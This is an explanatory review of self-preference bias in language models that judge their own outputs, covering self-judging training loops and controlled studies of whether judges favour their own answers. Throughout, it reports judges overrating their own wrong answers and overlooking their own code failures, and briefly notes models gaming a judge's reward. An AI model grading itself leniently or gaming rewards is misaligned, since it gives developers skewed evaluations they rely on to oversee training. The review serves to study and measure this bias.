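# Self-preference bias in language models that judge their own outputs, and whether it could entrench a model's first values

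## How a language model comes to judge its own outputs

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to grade its own texts more favourably than their quality justifies. A language model is a program that writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can grade in the same way. When given a question, an answer and a request for a mark out of five, it predicts a mark as the next token. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge. Developers use judges to compare models, to filter training data and to supply the signal from which other models learn. Judges often grade texts that they wrote themselves, and since 2023 researchers have reported that judges favour such texts, although they disagree about how much of this preference is undeserved.

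Developers began using language models as judges because human readers are slow and expensive. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) notes that a model's verdicts come close to those of human annotators on various tasks, and that a developer can get far more of them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds as another reason that human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve a model once it approaches human ability in a domain.

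If a model learns from its own verdicts, a bias in those verdicts also biases its training. A model that happened to start with one view of what is good might rate answers that reflect that view more highly, learn to give more of them, and judge the next batch the same way. Whether this can happen depends on how the judging works and on what developers do with the verdicts.

### Marking one text, choosing between two

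A judge can grade a single text or choose the better of two. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a study of agents (models that act over many steps) and the criteria for grading them, includes a single-text prompt. The judge receives one criterion and the record of what the agent did. It must return "satisfied", "violated" or "not applicable", with a one-sentence reason and, for a violation, the number of the offending step and an exact quotation from it. The judge must also not guess whether the agent succeeded in the end, because the guess could influence the verdict. With other single-text prompts, the judge gives a number, often from one to five.

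In the pairwise format, the judge compares two texts and picks the better one. Panickssery and colleagues gave the judge two summaries of a news article, one it had written and one by a different model or a human, and asked which was of higher quality. They did not tell the judge where the other summary came from.

A judge that slightly prefers the first of two texts and a judge that is certain it is better can both print "1". To measure the strength of the preference, researchers often use the probabilities the model assigns to every token that could come next. Suppose the judge gives probability 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "2", with the rest on tokens that aren't valid answers. Dividing 0.6 by the 0.8 that the two valid answers share gives a preference of 0.75 for the first text. Ratings can be averaged in the same way, so a judge that puts half its probability on "4" and half on "5" gives a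 4.5. Panickssery and colleagues computed both kinds of score. To put them on one scale, they divided the score for the judge's own text by the sum of the scores for the two texts. If the judge gives its own text 4.5 and the other text 4.0, the result is about 0.53, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

In pairwise judging, a model's preference depends on the order of the texts as well as their content. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. The standard remedy is to ask once in each order and average the two preferences. For example, a judge that always gives 0.9 to the first text would give its own text 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. The average is 0.5, which is correct for a judge with no preference between the texts themselves.

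Another option is to discard every pair on which the order changed the answer. For a judge like Llama 2, that leaves about one pair in nine, which is hardly a fair sample. Averaging keeps all the pairs, but for such an inconsistent judge the result depends on small differences in confidence between the two orders. All three models are old, so these rates should not be read as estimates for current ones. Calling the judge a second time with the order reversed is still an easy precaution, and a study of self-preference that skips it may be measuring the effect of where the judge's own text appeared.

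### When a text counts as the judge's own

"Its own output" sounds simple, but researchers and developers use the phrase for at least four situations.

In the simplest case, the same model writes a text and then judges it under different instructions. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in this sense, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself. A judge might prefer its own summaries without being able to tell that they are its own.

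Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so a model that grades an answer from last week's training run is strictly speaking a different model from the one that wrote it. Developers also use one release to grade another. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used its older model Kimi K2 to check the newer Kimi K2.5's answers to some visual puzzles during training, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

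Two models can be related without one being a version of the other, either because they share a starting point or because one learned from text that the other wrote. Kimi K2.5 is related to other models in both ways. Moonshot built it on a late checkpoint (a saved state) of Kimi K2 and then trained it on answers from K2, from a reasoning model called K2 Thinking and from several unnamed in-house models. When another model from this family judges K2.5's writing, it is therefore judging text close to its own.

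Finally, a model may judge its own earlier turn in the same conversation, such as when it is asked to criticise an answer it has just written. The layout of the conversation already marks the answer as the model's own, so the model doesn't need to recognise its style. An experimenter can remove this cue by pasting the same answer into a new conversation as if someone else had sent it.

### From verdicts to training

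AI feedback uses a language model's judgments as the training signal for a language model. The model in training first writes several answers to a prompt. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A judge then compares or scores the answers, and the developer converts the verdicts into a form that a training algorithm can use.

One way to turn judgments into training data is to pair answers to the same prompt, labeling a high-scoring one "chosen" and a low-scoring one "rejected". Another is to give every answer a numerical reward. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, does this with a round-robin tournament, in which each answer is compared with every other answer to the same prompt. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the answer's reward is its average score. In a group of four, an answer that wins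 two comparisons and ties the third gets 2.5 divided by 3, or about 0.83.

Reinforcement learning uses such rewards to make some answers more probable, usually those that were rewarded more than others. The algorithm behind Kimi K2.5 subtracts the average reward of all the answers to a prompt from each answer's reward, so an answer gains probability only if it scored above that average. If the judge adds the same bonus to every answer because its own model wrote them all, the average rises by the same amount and the subtraction cancels the bonus. Self-preference can still affect training if the bonus varies from answer to answer.

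Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works from the pairs and needs no separate reward. It compares the model in training with a reference model, a fixed copy that is usually the model as it stood when the round began. Write N for the probability that the new model gives to an answer and R for the probability that the reference gives. DPO looks at the margin

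m = β × ( log [N(chosen) / R(chosen)] − log [N(rejected) / R(rejected)] )

and adjusts the weights to reduce log(1 + e^(−m)), a quantity that shrinks as the margin grows. At the start N and R are equal and the margin is zero. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket comes to log 4, about 1.39. In words, DPO asks how far the new model has moved towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, with the old model as the baseline.

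The reference model also restrains how far the new model moves during training. In reinforcement learning, the developer reduces the reward by a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities drift from those of the reference. Kimi K2.5's penalty applies to every token and measures drift from the model that wrote the sampled answers. In DPO, the restraint is part of the formula. Each further increase in the margin brings a smaller benefit, and with a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference is enough to achieve most of that benefit.

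Developers want the restraint because judges are fallible, and a model trained hard to raise a judge's scores will find texts that score well for bad reasons. To stop Kimi K2 from gaming its reward, Moonshot included rules for the model's judge that forbid answers from opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why they are good.

A fixed reference model limits how far training can move the model in total. Many designs instead replace the reference after each round with the newly trained model, so the penalty limits each step but not the sum of the steps. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalises such a loop. In round t, the current model writes two answers to each prompt and scores them itself. A DPO-style update follows, with the current model as the reference, and the updated model writes and judges the answers in round t + 1. A self-judging loop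 is repeated training in which the model being trained, or its direct predecessor, supplies the judgments.

To simplify the mathematics, Fu and colleagues define the reward as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer. An answer therefore scores higher the more likely the model was to write it, with no prompt for a verdict and no stated criterion. Working systems mostly use prompted judges, so applying results about this simplified reward to them requires care.

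### Who writes, who judges, and by what standard

A training method's name is a poor guide to whether the model learns from judging its own outputs. Yang and colleagues, for example, define "self-improvement" as a repeated process in which each round builds on the one before without continuous human supervision, but their definition allows outside teachers, verifiers and reward models. Self-preference depends on who writes the candidate answers, whether the judge stays frozen or changes along with the model, and who wrote the standard that the judge applies.

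Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, set the pattern for much of what followed. In the first phase, as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes it, the model learns to critique and revise its own responses using a written list of principles, the constitution. The model is therefore judging its own earlier turn in the same conversation, and the revised responses become training data. The second phase is the AI-feedback procedure itself. The model writes pairs of responses to a prompt and, according to TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026), a separate model decides which of the two fits the constitution better. These decisions are used to train a preference model, which outputs a score that serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model in training writes all the candidates, but the judge is separate and does not change as that model learns.

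People wrote the standard, and different people could have written a different one. Anthropic tested this by drawing up a constitution from statements by members of the public that passed a threshold of consensus in both of the participants' opinion groups. It overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by roughly half in concepts and values. Anthropic had asked the public for statements such as "The AI should not do X", but training principles usually take the form "Choose the response that is more X", so converting the statements into principles required some subjective judgment.

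Anthropic later used a variant of the method to shape Claude's character, with the model doing more of the work. Anthropic supplied the traits, and Claude wrote messages that a user might send relating to each one, such as questions about values. Claude then produced several responses to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the character it had been shown. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings.

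Yuan and colleagues removed the separate judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Starting from Llama 2 70B, they had the model write several answers to each prompt and score each one out of five, following a scoring prompt. They then trained the model with DPO on the best and worst answers to each prompt, and the updated model wrote and scored the answers in the next round. Humans still wrote the scoring prompt and some examples to start the process. Because the judge changes with every update, any bias in its scoring can shift in either direction from round to round, whereas in Constitutional AI the judge's bias stays fixed.

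In 2025, Moonshot brought self-judging into a large commercial model, Kimi K2. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 writes responses as the "actor" and then, as the "critic", ranks them by comparing pairs against several sets of rubrics. A core set covers clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. Another prohibits flattery and self-praise, and human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The critic may weigh any rubric that isn't mandatory against its own prior inclinations.

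K2's critic first learned to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it with results from tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The hope is that this will also make the critic better at judging replies that a program can't check. That is plausible for factual accuracy or sound reasoning, but it is much less clear how training on solved equations could help the critic judge whether a reply on assisted dying is fair.

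Moonshot noted that its rubrics penalise hedging and reward a single decisive answer, so the critic may favour responses that sound confident even where caution or several perspectives would be more appropriate. This preference comes from the rubrics, which would push a judge from another company in the same direction. An evaluator who later found Kimi K2 overconfident would have to rule out the rubrics as the cause before attributing the overconfidence to self-preference.

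For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot extended the approach to coding agents, search agents and other settings. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* describes "generative reward models", judges that write out an evaluation, and says they follow Kimi's "internal value criteria". These include helpfulness, relevance, level of detail and the look of finished work. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to keep the model from overfitting to one. Its account of these reward models does not state which model does the judging or whether that model's weights change during training.

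The Chinese developer DeepSeek trains separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then trains a single model to imitate them all. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that reward models suited to each field guide the specialists' reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a secondary summary, the model being trained also acts as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify, and training improves its answering and judging together. The final model then inherits the specialists' habits by imitating them.

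*AudioRSI* makes the same choice on a smaller scale. Its critic is a copy of the actor's weights, which keeps the critic's standard close to what the actor can do. Training adds the critic's reward, with equal weight, to a reward for reaching the correct outcome. The critic therefore mainly distinguishes between lines of reasoning that earn the same outcome reward, but questions of values have no outcome reward to combine with the critic's.

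In all these loops, the candidates come from the model in training, so a uniform bonus for the judge's own text cancels out. Earlier stages of the same pipelines can mix answers from several sources. To assemble the first training examples for Kimi K2, Moonshot collected answers from its previous model, K1.5, and from several in-house specialist models, then had language models or human judges filter them. In a mixed pool, a judge that favours its own model's answers changes how much the new model learns from each source, and subtracting the average score does not correct this. Moonshot does not name the language models that did the filtering.

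*Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, explains that Claude uses the constitution to construct several kinds of training data, including responses in line with its values and "rankings of possible responses", and that these can be used to train future versions. It leaves a similar gap, because it does not disclose which Claude model does the ranking, whether that is the model in training or a predecessor, or whether it stays frozen. Anthropic wrote the constitution and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but it asked both outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments while drafting it, so the standard does not come entirely from outside Claude.

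## What counts as self-preference bias, and how much survives controls

The obvious measure of self-preference bias is raw self-preference, which is how often a judge picks its own answers over those of other models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues called this tendency self-enhancement in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a paper that helped establish the use of language models as judges. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues count that paper among several early ones in which larger and more capable models showed more of the tendency.

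A model can prefer its own answers without being biased, because more capable models write better answers and a fair judge would prefer those too. For example, if a model answers every question better than a much weaker rival and always picks its own answer, its raw self-preference is 100% even though it has no bias.

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested how much of the self-preference this explanation accounts for. They had 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, compare their own answers with those of the same seven other models, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. The questions came from three benchmarks with checkable answers: MATH500 (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions of fact) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

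Judges that did better on the tasks chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.77 on the three benchmarks. They were also better at spotting the correct answer in a pair. On tasks like these, ranking models by raw self-preference comes close to ranking them by ability.

### Comparison with an independent verdict

To separate bias from ability, researchers give each pair of answers an oracle label, an independent verdict on which answer is better. The verdict comes from a test, a human or a panel of uninvolved models. The judge's accuracy, A, here means the share of pairs in which the oracle label marks the judge's own answer as better. The legitimate rate, L, is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better, and the illegitimate rate, I, is how often it does so when that answer is worse.

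The judge then picks itself in A × L + (1 − A) × I of all pairs, and it deserved to win in A of them. The difference is the bias, which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, arrange as

bias = (1 − A) × I − A × (1 − L)

The first term is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and the second is the share in which it rejects its own answer when it is better. Suppose the judge's answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs (an accuracy of 0.6), and the judge picks it in 54 of them (a legitimate rate of 0.9). In the 40 pairs where its answer is worse, the judge still picks its own answer in 20 (an illegitimate rate of 0.5). The judge gives itself 74 wins when it deserved 60, so the bias is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14.

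The two terms can also cancel. If the same judge had a legitimate rate of two-thirds, it would deny itself 20 deserved wins and give itself 20 undeserved ones. Its bias would be zero, even though it judged 40 of the 100 pairs wrongly. Studies therefore often report the illegitimate rate by itself.

Chen, Wei and colleagues call it harmful self-preference when a judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one. When Qwen2.5-72B, the best performer among their judges, was wrong and the other model was right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Across all pairs, it picked its own answer only 55% and 52% of the time. On both benchmarks, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to choose their own wrong answers. This trend was weaker on programming tasks.

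The same study concludes that strong models prefer their own answers mostly for good reason. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on MATH500, and only one of the two answers was correct, its pick was right about 97% of the time. This is compatible with the 86% illegitimate rate, which covers only the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, and a strong model has few of those. For example, if a model is right in 95 of 100 pairs and picks itself in all 95, and also picks itself in 86% of the other five, or about four, then 95 of the 99 wins it gives itself are deserved.

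Many tasks that developers give judges have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond the Surface*, 2025) took their oracle labels from a panel of three models that did not compete: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They sampled 500 examples from each of AlpacaEval (open-ended user requests), a German-to-English translation set and TruthfulQA (questions that test whether answers repeat common falsehoods). Their bias score is the share of wins a judge gives itself minus the share the panel gives that judge.

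One pair of models shows why the panel is needed. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself 52.3% of the wins. The panel gave it 54.5%, so by this standard Qwen slightly underrated itself. Comparing only the two models' own judgments would suggest mild self-preference by one or the other, because Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%.

The panel's labels are only roughly accurate, however. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared them with human annotators' labels on 100 requests that a large and a small Llama model had both answered. The panel gave the large model 66% of the wins and the humans gave it 63%, but they agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. Chance agreement at those rates would be about 54%. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in an overall share of wins, but they distort an illegitimate rate more, because a judge's correct choice can look like bias when the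 panel mislabels the pair.

In tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights had a bias score of 41.7 percentage points, while the version with 14 billion had 2.1. They recommend larger models as judges, which is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but the small model's high score doesn't necessarily mean that it prefers its own answers. A judge that picked winners by coin toss would give a tiny model half the wins against a far stronger opponent. If the panel gave that model 5% of the wins, the formula above would produce a bias score of 45 points even though the judge had no preference.

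Two changes lowered the bias score. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's score against a larger Llama model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. DeepSeek-V3 was left off the panel for this test. Training a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations left them with scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points. The score therefore depends partly on the style of the answers and on the models' training data, although neither change removed it completely.

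### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Coin-tossing is an extreme case of a common problem. If the judge got a question wrong, the question was probably hard for it, so the judge may also fail to recognise the correct answer and pick a wrong one, no matter who wrote it.

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. They start from a question on which the judge's answer was worse than that of a reference model. They then find another model whose answer to the same question was also worse than the reference answer, and ask the judge to compare this substitute with the reference. If several substitutes exist, they average the results. Only the excess counts as self-preference bias:

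excess = I − S

Here S is the rate at which the judge picks the substitutes. In the earlier example, the judge picked its own worse answer 50% of the time. If it picks the substitutes 45% of the time, the excess is 0.05. Of the 0.20 of unearned credit, the judge would have given 0.18 to any similarly poor answer and gave the other 0.02 only to its own.

They applied the control to four earlier experimental designs, including those of both Chen papers, using nine datasets, 16 models and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, judge error explained 89.6% of the measured bias, leaving 10.4%.

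Results vary a good deal around that average. The figure appears to be the mean reduction across 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the summarisation tests, since the reductions in the paper's main table average to the same figure. Some judges picked the substitutes more often than their own answers. These cases count as reductions of more than 100%, so they offset judges that do favour themselves. Capping every reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. With the summarisation tests included, 28 of 54 combinations still show a statistically significant excess, though even in those the control removes about three-quarters of the illegitimate rate on average.

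Two of the largest excesses were on MMLU. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, and 19.3 points of that were excess. Llama 3.3-70B did so 65.4% of the time, with an excess of 23.3 points. These figures come from only 50 and 58 examples, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Gemma 2 9B had a similar excess on AlpacaEval, 22.9 points out of 43.5%, based on 324 examples. On MATH500, by contrast, seven of the 11 judges picked the substitutes at least as often as their own answers.

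The control also reverses the finding about size. The table gives Roytburg and colleagues' results for six Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, all compared with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Judge (billions of weights) | Picks its own worse answer (%) | Excess over substitutes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 | 35.8 | 3.3 |
| 14 | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3 | 11.9 |

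The smallest judge performs at chance, picking the worse answer half the time whether it or another model wrote that answer. The largest, the 32-billion model, picks its own worse answer less than half as often as the smallest does, but it makes only about half as many of these mistakes when another model wrote the worse answer. A developer who wants an accurate judge should still choose the largest model, even though it shows the clearest sign of self-preference.

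The summarisation study by Panickssery and colleagues fared worst in the reruns. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 again judged summaries of news articles, this time with oracle labels from GPT-5. Both models picked their own inferior summaries about half the time, and picked the substitutes 17.8 to 22.8 points more often. This does not support a positive bias in either model, but it is only weak evidence that they underrate their own summaries. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models: Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B. A summary by one of these could lose to the reference and still be better than GPT-4's.

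### How far to trust the substitutes

The control matches answers only on whether they lost to the reference, and this can mislead in either direction.

A judge might favour text by related models as well as its own. A substitute from the same family would then attract some of the same bias, and subtracting it would hide real bias. Roytburg and colleagues included such substitutes in their main analysis, but the results changed only slightly when they left them out. That is reassuring about models that share a name, but less so about models related in other ways. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because they learned from one another's outputs or from similar data. No choice of substitutes can fully rule out this relatedness.

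A mismatch in quality can have the opposite effect. When a strong judge's answer loses, it may lose narrowly, while a weaker model's answer to the same question may be plainly bad. Even a fair judge would pick the narrow loser more often, and the control would count the difference as excess self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues tried to rule this out. They compared each judge's overall share of wins with that of its substitutes and found a correlation of 0.85. They also repeated the analysis on the three benchmarks with checkable answers, using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy as substitutes. Averaged over those benchmarks, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, with a standard error of 3.8. For Qwen2.5-32B it fell from 11.6 to 3.9, with a standard error of 3.9, so it could easily be zero. They read these results as agreeing with the main analysis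 because most judges kept the same sign, but the drop suggests that some of the excess in the strongest judges comes from better answers.

Multiple-choice questions can also make a judge seem to favour its own writing when it is only being consistent about the answer. A judge that wrongly answers C will tend to pick any response that concludes C, including its own, over a substitute that wrongly concludes D. This could partly explain why such a strong bias remains on MMLU, which has fixed options.

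In a related check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the same three benchmarks, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell to 7.9 points again, while Qwen2.5-32B's barely changed, at 11.8. For Llama 3.3-70B it rose from 4.4 to 13.5. For these three judges at least, agreement about the answer can't account for the whole preference, so something in the reasoning or the wording must also play a part.

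The control also weakens the evidence for one proposed remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that judges pick their own wrong answers less often if they write out their reasoning before the verdict. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results. On MMLU, the excess for Llama 3.3-70B was 9.7 points with written reasoning and 23.3 without, but on MATH500, the excess for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 without. The comparison is only approximate because the number of examples differs between the two conditions, but it doesn't support relying on written reasoning to remove the bias.

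The errors that the control removes still matter in a self-judging loop. A judge that can't tell its own right answers from its wrong ones will reward wrong answers during training, whether or not it would make the same mistake about another model's text. The excess measures only how much a judge favors answers because it wrote them, and any favoritism that applies equally to all its answers cancels out in such a loop. A developer could therefore choose a judge with no excess and still train a model on badly mistaken judgments.

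### Answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of answers in which neither was better, so that a fair judge would have no reason to favour its own.

Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests. Two models outside this group, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equal answers from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. A preference counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

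Yang, Hu and colleagues measured how often a judge picked its own answer and subtracted a baseline. To find the baseline, they gave the judge pairs of equally good answers written by two other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge picked it.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which gave it the highest bias score, 0.307. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed with 0.226. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. In all, eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear bias.

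The quality of a model's answers had no clear relationship with its bias score. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored close to zero, while its successor V3.2 had the second-highest score. Yang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether each model could pick the better of two answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Thirteen models did so at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. The bias scores of the other seven models are less meaningful. Kimi K2 Thinking picked the better answer only 51% of the time, so its bias score of −0.102 may have little to do with who wrote the answers.

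The baseline also fails to remove general preferences for features such as length or style, which is its stated purpose. Each pair of outside answers enters it twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge that chooses consistently picks the target in exactly one of the two cases, so the baseline always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. LongCat's 43.4% means only that it chose consistently on about 87% of the outside pairs.

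Subtracting this number corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but not for a style that judges in general favor. LongCat may write in a style that most judges favor more than the two scorers did, in which case the other 19 models would pick LongCat's answers about as often as LongCat does. Claude's negative score could have a similar explanation, with most judges favoring its answers less than the scorers did. The other models' verdicts on the same pairs would show whether these explanations are right.

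The scoring is noisy too. The two scorers differed by 0.54 points on average when grading the same answer, about twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Human experts who sorted a deliberately difficult set of answers by quality agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels in 79.8% of cases. When a strong and a weak model receive the same noisy score, the strong model's answer is more likely to be the better one, so a judge that prefers it for its quality will seem biased towards it.

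Yang, Hu and colleagues also tried a different prompt on four of the models with high bias. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the verdict. This lowered the bias score by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat.

### Judging by a checklist

Developers increasingly have judges apply a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. A narrow criterion, such as whether the text contains a comma, seems to leave little room for favouritism. Pombal and colleagues tested this by having 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge their own answers and one another's.

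Pombal and colleagues began with criteria that a program can check. In IFEval, these are formatting and wording instructions, such as a ban on commas. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion is a test that the code must pass. They counted how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for models outside its family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means that the judge overlooks its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models.

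Like the substitutes, this compares a judge's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards others. The match is looser, because the failures may come from different questions.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were statistically significant. The ratios were much larger on LiveCodeBench, at 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it judges code accurately, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and so rarely overlooks other models' failures. A judge that overlooks 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20.

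GPT-5's failures may be harder to detect, since a model that is good at programming makes subtler mistakes. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them and recalculated the ratios within each group. In the hardest group, the ratio for GPT-oss-120B dropped to 1.13, which is consistent with no bias, although it was higher in the easier groups. GPT-5's ratio also fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups where it had failures to judge.

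This rules out the possibility that the errors are hard for judges in general to catch, but GPT-5 may have blind spots of its own. A model that makes a reasoning error while writing a program could make the same error while checking it. It would then overlook its own errors more often than other models' errors, even if it had no preference for its own code. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this kind of problem with their check using matching wrong answers, but they did not test GPT-5 as a judge of its own work.

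Pombal and colleagues also compared judging formats on IFEval, using only the open models. Self-preference was considerably stronger when the judge chose between two answers than when it scored one answer or checked it against criteria. They suggest that a judge can identify its own text more easily when comparing it directly with another answer. Most evidence in the other studies comes from pairwise judging, so it may overstate the bias in systems that score one answer at a time. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias on IFEval but did not eliminate it.

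To test more subjective criteria, they used HealthBench, which evaluates medical advice in conversation. Its criteria range from factual accuracy to tone, and no program can check them. They compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five large models, one from each family. After adjustment for each judge's overall strictness, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the majority vote did, and Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model, scored itself 10.9 points higher. A few points can change the order of leading models on a benchmark. The two Llama 4 models, however, overlooked their own failures less often than those of unrelated models.

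Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals than for those about following instructions, which are easier to verify. The reference on HealthBench is a vote among models, including relatives of most of the judges, and Pombal and colleagues argue that this makes their figures too low. If the judges share a preference that patients or doctors don't, the vote would not reveal the resulting error at all.

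The same model can show opposite biases in different tests, so a bias measured on one task is a poor guide to the same judge on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured other models' answers in Yang, Hu and colleagues' equal-quality comparisons, showed no clear bias on HealthBench, and overlooked its own failures almost twice as often as others' on LiveCodeBench. Llama 3.3-70B had one of the largest excesses that Roytburg and colleagues found on MMLU, but no positive excess on MATH500 and a clearly negative score from Yang, Hu and colleagues. None of the judges in these studies was released after 2025.

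## Whether models recognise their own text, and whether that causes the preference

Some judges still favour their own answers after the controls, possibly because they recognise those answers as their own. To test this explanation, researchers have to measure recognition separately from preference. A judge recognises its own text if, when asked which text it wrote, it answers correctly more often than it would by guessing.

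A model can prefer its own text without recognising it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) compares such a model to a person who imitates an admired author. The model writes in a style it regards as good, and rates that style highly whoever wrote the text. A model can also recognise its own text without preferring it. For example, it might identify an answer as its own because the answer opens by praising the user's question, then mark it down because the rubric forbids such openings.

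### Picking out one's own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether self-recognition and self-preference are linked. They took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries) and CNN/DailyMail (articles with three or four short highlights). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 wrote summaries in the same formats as the human ones. The researchers removed giveaways such as bullet points and introductory phrases. They then asked each model which of two summaries it preferred and, in a separate prompt, which of the two it had written.

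GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance. GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.54 on XSUM and 0.48 on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 gave it 0.51 on both. On CNN/DailyMail, Llama 2 changed its answer in nearly every pair when the order of the summaries was swapped.

All three models could tell their own summaries from human ones most easily, but Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models did worse when they saw one summary at a time and had to say whether they had written it. GPT-4 could still discriminate to some extent, but it very rarely said yes, even to its own summaries. The other two models tended to say yes to every summary.

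Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means they trained the models further, in this case to pick their own summary from a pair. They used summaries of 500 articles for training and the other 500 articles for testing. They report that both models reached over 90% accuracy, and the detailed results for GPT-3.5 are consistent with this. The average probability it gave its own summary rose to 0.90 on XSUM and 0.96 on CNN/DailyMail when it had trained on the same dataset, and to about 0.75 when it had trained on the other one.

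The Llama 2 results are harder to reconcile with the headline claim of 90% accuracy. No version trained for recognition had an average recognition probability above 0.80, and the version trained on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles still changed its answer in 93% of pairs from that dataset when the order of the texts was reversed. Average probability and accuracy are different measures, but a model that changes its answer this often can't be 90% accurate over both orders. The case for a causal link therefore depends mostly on the GPT-3.5 results.

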